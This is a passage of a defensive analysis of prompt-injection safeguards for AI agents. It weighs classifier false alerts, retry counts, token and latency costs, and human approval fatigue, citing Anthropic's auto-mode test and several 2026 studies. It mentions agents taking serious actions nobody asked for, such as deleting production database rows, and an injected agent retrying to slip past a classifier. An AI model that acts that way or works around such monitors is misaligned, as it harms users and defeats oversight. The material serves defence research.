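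In Anthropic's test, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls. If errors were independent, a session with 200 harmless calls would have about a 55% chance of at least one wrong refusal, so more than half of such sessions would fail if every refusal ended the session. If the agent could retry instead, it would need less than one retry per session on average. Twenty wrong refusals would take about 5,000 harmless calls on average.

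Wrong refusals probably aren't independent, because after a refusal the agent often proposes something similar, which the classifier may refuse for the same reason. If they were independent, three in a row would almost never happen. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, one of the companies using auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a refusal. That figure counts wrong and correct refusals together.

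A retry also helps only if the task can be done another way. A coding agent that isn't allowed to delete a folder can often move it instead, but an agent that has to pay a particular bill has no safer substitute. It will propose the same payment again or give up, and in an unattended run the whole task then fails because of the false alert. Even when another way exists, the agent has to find it. In the AttriGuard test described earlier, the agent did not recover from any of the nine wrongly blocked proposals.

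Retries also help attackers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, observes that agents are designed to look for alternative paths after a refusal. An agent following an injection therefore gets at least three attempts. At the classifier's 5.7% miss rate for exfiltration, three attempts would give it about a 16% chance of getting past the classifier if the errors were independent.

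An alert could lower the number of refusals allowed before the system asks a person. For example, the system could ask after the first refusal in a session with an alert and after the third in any other session. A false alert would then have no effect unless the authorizer also refused a call.

### Tokens and waiting time

Extra checks also use computation, which providers usually charge for by the token (a word or part of a word). The figures below, from *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, are averages per attacked task with GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

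| | AgentDojo, no defence | AgentDojo, SARA | AgentDyn, no defence | AgentDyn, SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens, agent | 13.54K | 17.01K | 19.74K | 25.75K |
| Input tokens, SARA's checks | None | 8.85K | None | 17.86K |
| Input tokens, total | 13.54K | 25.86K | 19.74K | 43.61K |
| Model calls, agent | 4.25 | 4.87 | 5.55 | 6.55 |
| Model calls, SARA's checks | None | 2.42 | None | 4.91 |

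SARA roughly doubled the number of input tokens. About three-quarters of the increase came from its own checks, and the rest came from the agent having to plan again after a refusal.

A false alert would account for only a small part of this overhead, because SARA writes a contract and examines tool outputs in every task, even when it raises no alert. In the password task, a false alert would add a review of the payment and, if the reviewer refused it, some replanning. The table also covers only attacked tasks, where many refusals are correct, so it doesn't show SARA's overhead in ordinary use.

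The paper didn't measure waiting time, because that depends heavily on the network and the deployment. Small scanners are fast. Chennabasappa and colleagues timed Prompt Guard 2 on 512 tokens of text, using an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The larger version took 92.4 milliseconds and the smaller one took 19.3. In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026), the scanner for retrieved passages took a median of 9.7 milliseconds, and all the checks together took 61.2. That paper gives the language model's response time as 300 to 2,000 milliseconds.

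Nobody would notice such a delay on a one-line confirmation, but long documents take longer to scan. A 10,000-token page has about 20 segments of 512 tokens. Scanning them one after another would take the larger Prompt Guard about 1.8 seconds and the smaller one about 0.4 seconds, though scanning several at once would be faster.

Occasional slow scans can matter more than typical ones. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) timed a small classifier for unsafe prompts on a T4 graphics processor. The median time was 41 milliseconds, but the 99th percentile was 326 milliseconds. The test used only 100 prompts, so the 99th percentile depends on one or two slow cases.

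A false alert adds delay when the system responds to it, which may mean making another model call or waiting for a person. The time spent scanning isn't part of this delay, because the system scans every output anyway. The wait for a person can last for hours if the user has left the agent running unattended. ClawGuard avoids a long wait by treating no answer as a refusal, but the task can still fail if nobody answers.

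### How well people review an agent's commands

Asking a person makes sense only if the person is likely to catch a bad call. Anthropic published a test of this in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it didn't run anything dangerous.

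The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that testers approved. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so having people check those commands would have cut the number missed in this test only from 116 to 110.

People also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. This is direct evidence that frequent questions make each answer less useful, although the post doesn't report whether the dangerous command's position in the session was random.

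The artificial setting could have affected the result in either direction. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have approved commands more readily than they would at work, but knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. The published figures include the testers' detection rate but not their false-positive rate, which is how often they refused harmless commands.

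Anthropic has an interest in the outcome too, because it published the test when it announced auto mode as the default. Willison finds the fatigue entirely believable but notes that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

Anthropic supplemented the test with real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

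This comparison is weaker than the controlled test. Users chose their own mode, so people who approved commands by hand may also have had riskier work. Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they also depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode. They don't show how often serious harm occurs in ordinary use.

### Approval rates and fatigue

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts according to Anthropic's earlier post, and 97% according to its August post. Anthropic takes the later figure as a sign that many users approve by reflex. But most commands are probably safe, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. The same users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans when asked to approve them. This suggests that they pay more attention to a plan than to a single command, though people can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to security.

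Users' settings are better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts turned off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions ran with automatic approval. In 31, a person approved a prompt that didn't explain what the command would do. Some reports involved both. The reports cover only failures, so they don't show how often automatic approval is harmless.

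False alerts that ask the user for approval can weaken security as well as take up time. When attacks are rare, most alerts are false, so a user who always clicks "approve" will be right nearly every time and will probably approve the rare real attack too. A user who gets tired of the questions may turn them off, which also removes the protection against real attacks.

A developer might try to ask users fewer questions by learning from their past answers. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against this because repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work. Twenty approved payments are therefore weak evidence that the user would want the agent to make the next one without asking.

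### When the prompt carries a warning

None of these figures measure how people respond to a prompt that includes an injection alert. The nearest evidence comes from *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), in which 303 people did ordinary tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV changed the agent's ranking of job candidates. Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning.

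| Warning | Noticed something unusual | Identified the attack |
|---|---|---|
| A single notice at the start | 8.6% | 2.7% |
| A reminder beside every response | 20.0% | Not given here |
| An alert that interrupts after suspicious output | 25.0% | 17.2% |

The interrupting alert worked best when participants could check the output easily. In a web-search task, it raised the share who noticed a problem from 9.8% to 50%. In an email task that needed closer checking, the share rose only from 9.3% to 15%. Some participants who missed the attack trusted the agent more after seeing a warning, because they took it as a sign that the system was protecting them.

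The results are only a rough guide to tool-call prompts. The study measured whether people noticed a problem, but participants didn't have to allow or refuse a call. The method description gives three groups of about 100 people, while the results table gives groups of 183, 60 and 60. Every task contained an attack, so the study can't show how a run of false alerts would affect people's response to a true one.

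A false alert should take less of the user's time if it is easy to check. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) argues that a prompt such as "Allow this action?" gives the user too little information to decide. In the password task, a prompt that mentioned only a possible injection would be almost as unhelpful. If the prompt quoted "Password updated." and showed the payee, the amount and the source of the account number, the user could dismiss the alert in a few seconds. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests showing whether the user could recover from the action. The quoted text should be short and clearly labelled as coming from an outside source, because in a real attack its author may be trying to persuade the user as well as the agent.

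### Choosing a response for each tool

The scanner's false-positive rate limits which responses to an alert are practical. The table assumes 1,000 harmless tasks with ten outputs each, independent errors, and a reviewer that refuses 5% of the harmless tasks that trigger an alert.

| Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks lost if every alert stops the task | Tasks interrupted if the system asks a person | Tasks with a wrong refusal if a model reviews them |
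|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 651 | 651 | 33 |
| 1% | 96 | 96 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10 | Fewer than 1 |

At a false-alert rate of 10%, stopping the task or asking a person is impractical, and the alert is useful only as evidence for an automatic review. At 1%, asking about every alert would still interrupt nearly one task in ten, so the system should ask only if the next call could do serious damage. At 0.1%, stopping the task may be acceptable if the user can easily start it again.

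Web browsing is likely to produce many false alerts. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners on pages built mostly around injections found on real websites, and on a clean copy of each page. The paper's own small scanner flagged 1.35% of the clean pages in HTML and 7.40% in Markdown, a simpler text format. GPT-6 Astra, prompted to act as a scanner, flagged about 14% to 15%. If errors were independent, an agent that reads ten pages per task would get at least one false alert from the small scanner in 13% of tasks with HTML and 54% with Markdown. Ordinary pages may cause fewer false alerts, because most of the test pages came from a collection that a classifier or pattern search had already flagged as suspicious.

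A browsing agent should therefore usually record the alert and keep reading. The alert matters when the agent proposes a call with side effects, and in many browsing tasks it never does. The agent can also reasonably drop a flagged page when it has other sources for the same information.

A model's review and a retry are usually enough for changes that the user can undo, such as edits to a document with version history. A wrong refusal adds a few steps, and the user can reverse a wrong approval. Asking the user about each edit would use up attention they may need for a more serious tool call later.

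Asking a person makes more sense for payments, permanent deletions and messages to new recipients, because the possible loss is large and the agent often has no alternative to try after a refusal. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, despite the testers' poor results. That advice is consistent with the results if questions are rare enough for people to read them, but Anthropic's study didn't test rare questions. In an unattended run, the system could hold the payment for the user to decide on later and let the agent finish the rest of the task. A false alert on "Password updated." would then delay the bill payment without cancelling it.
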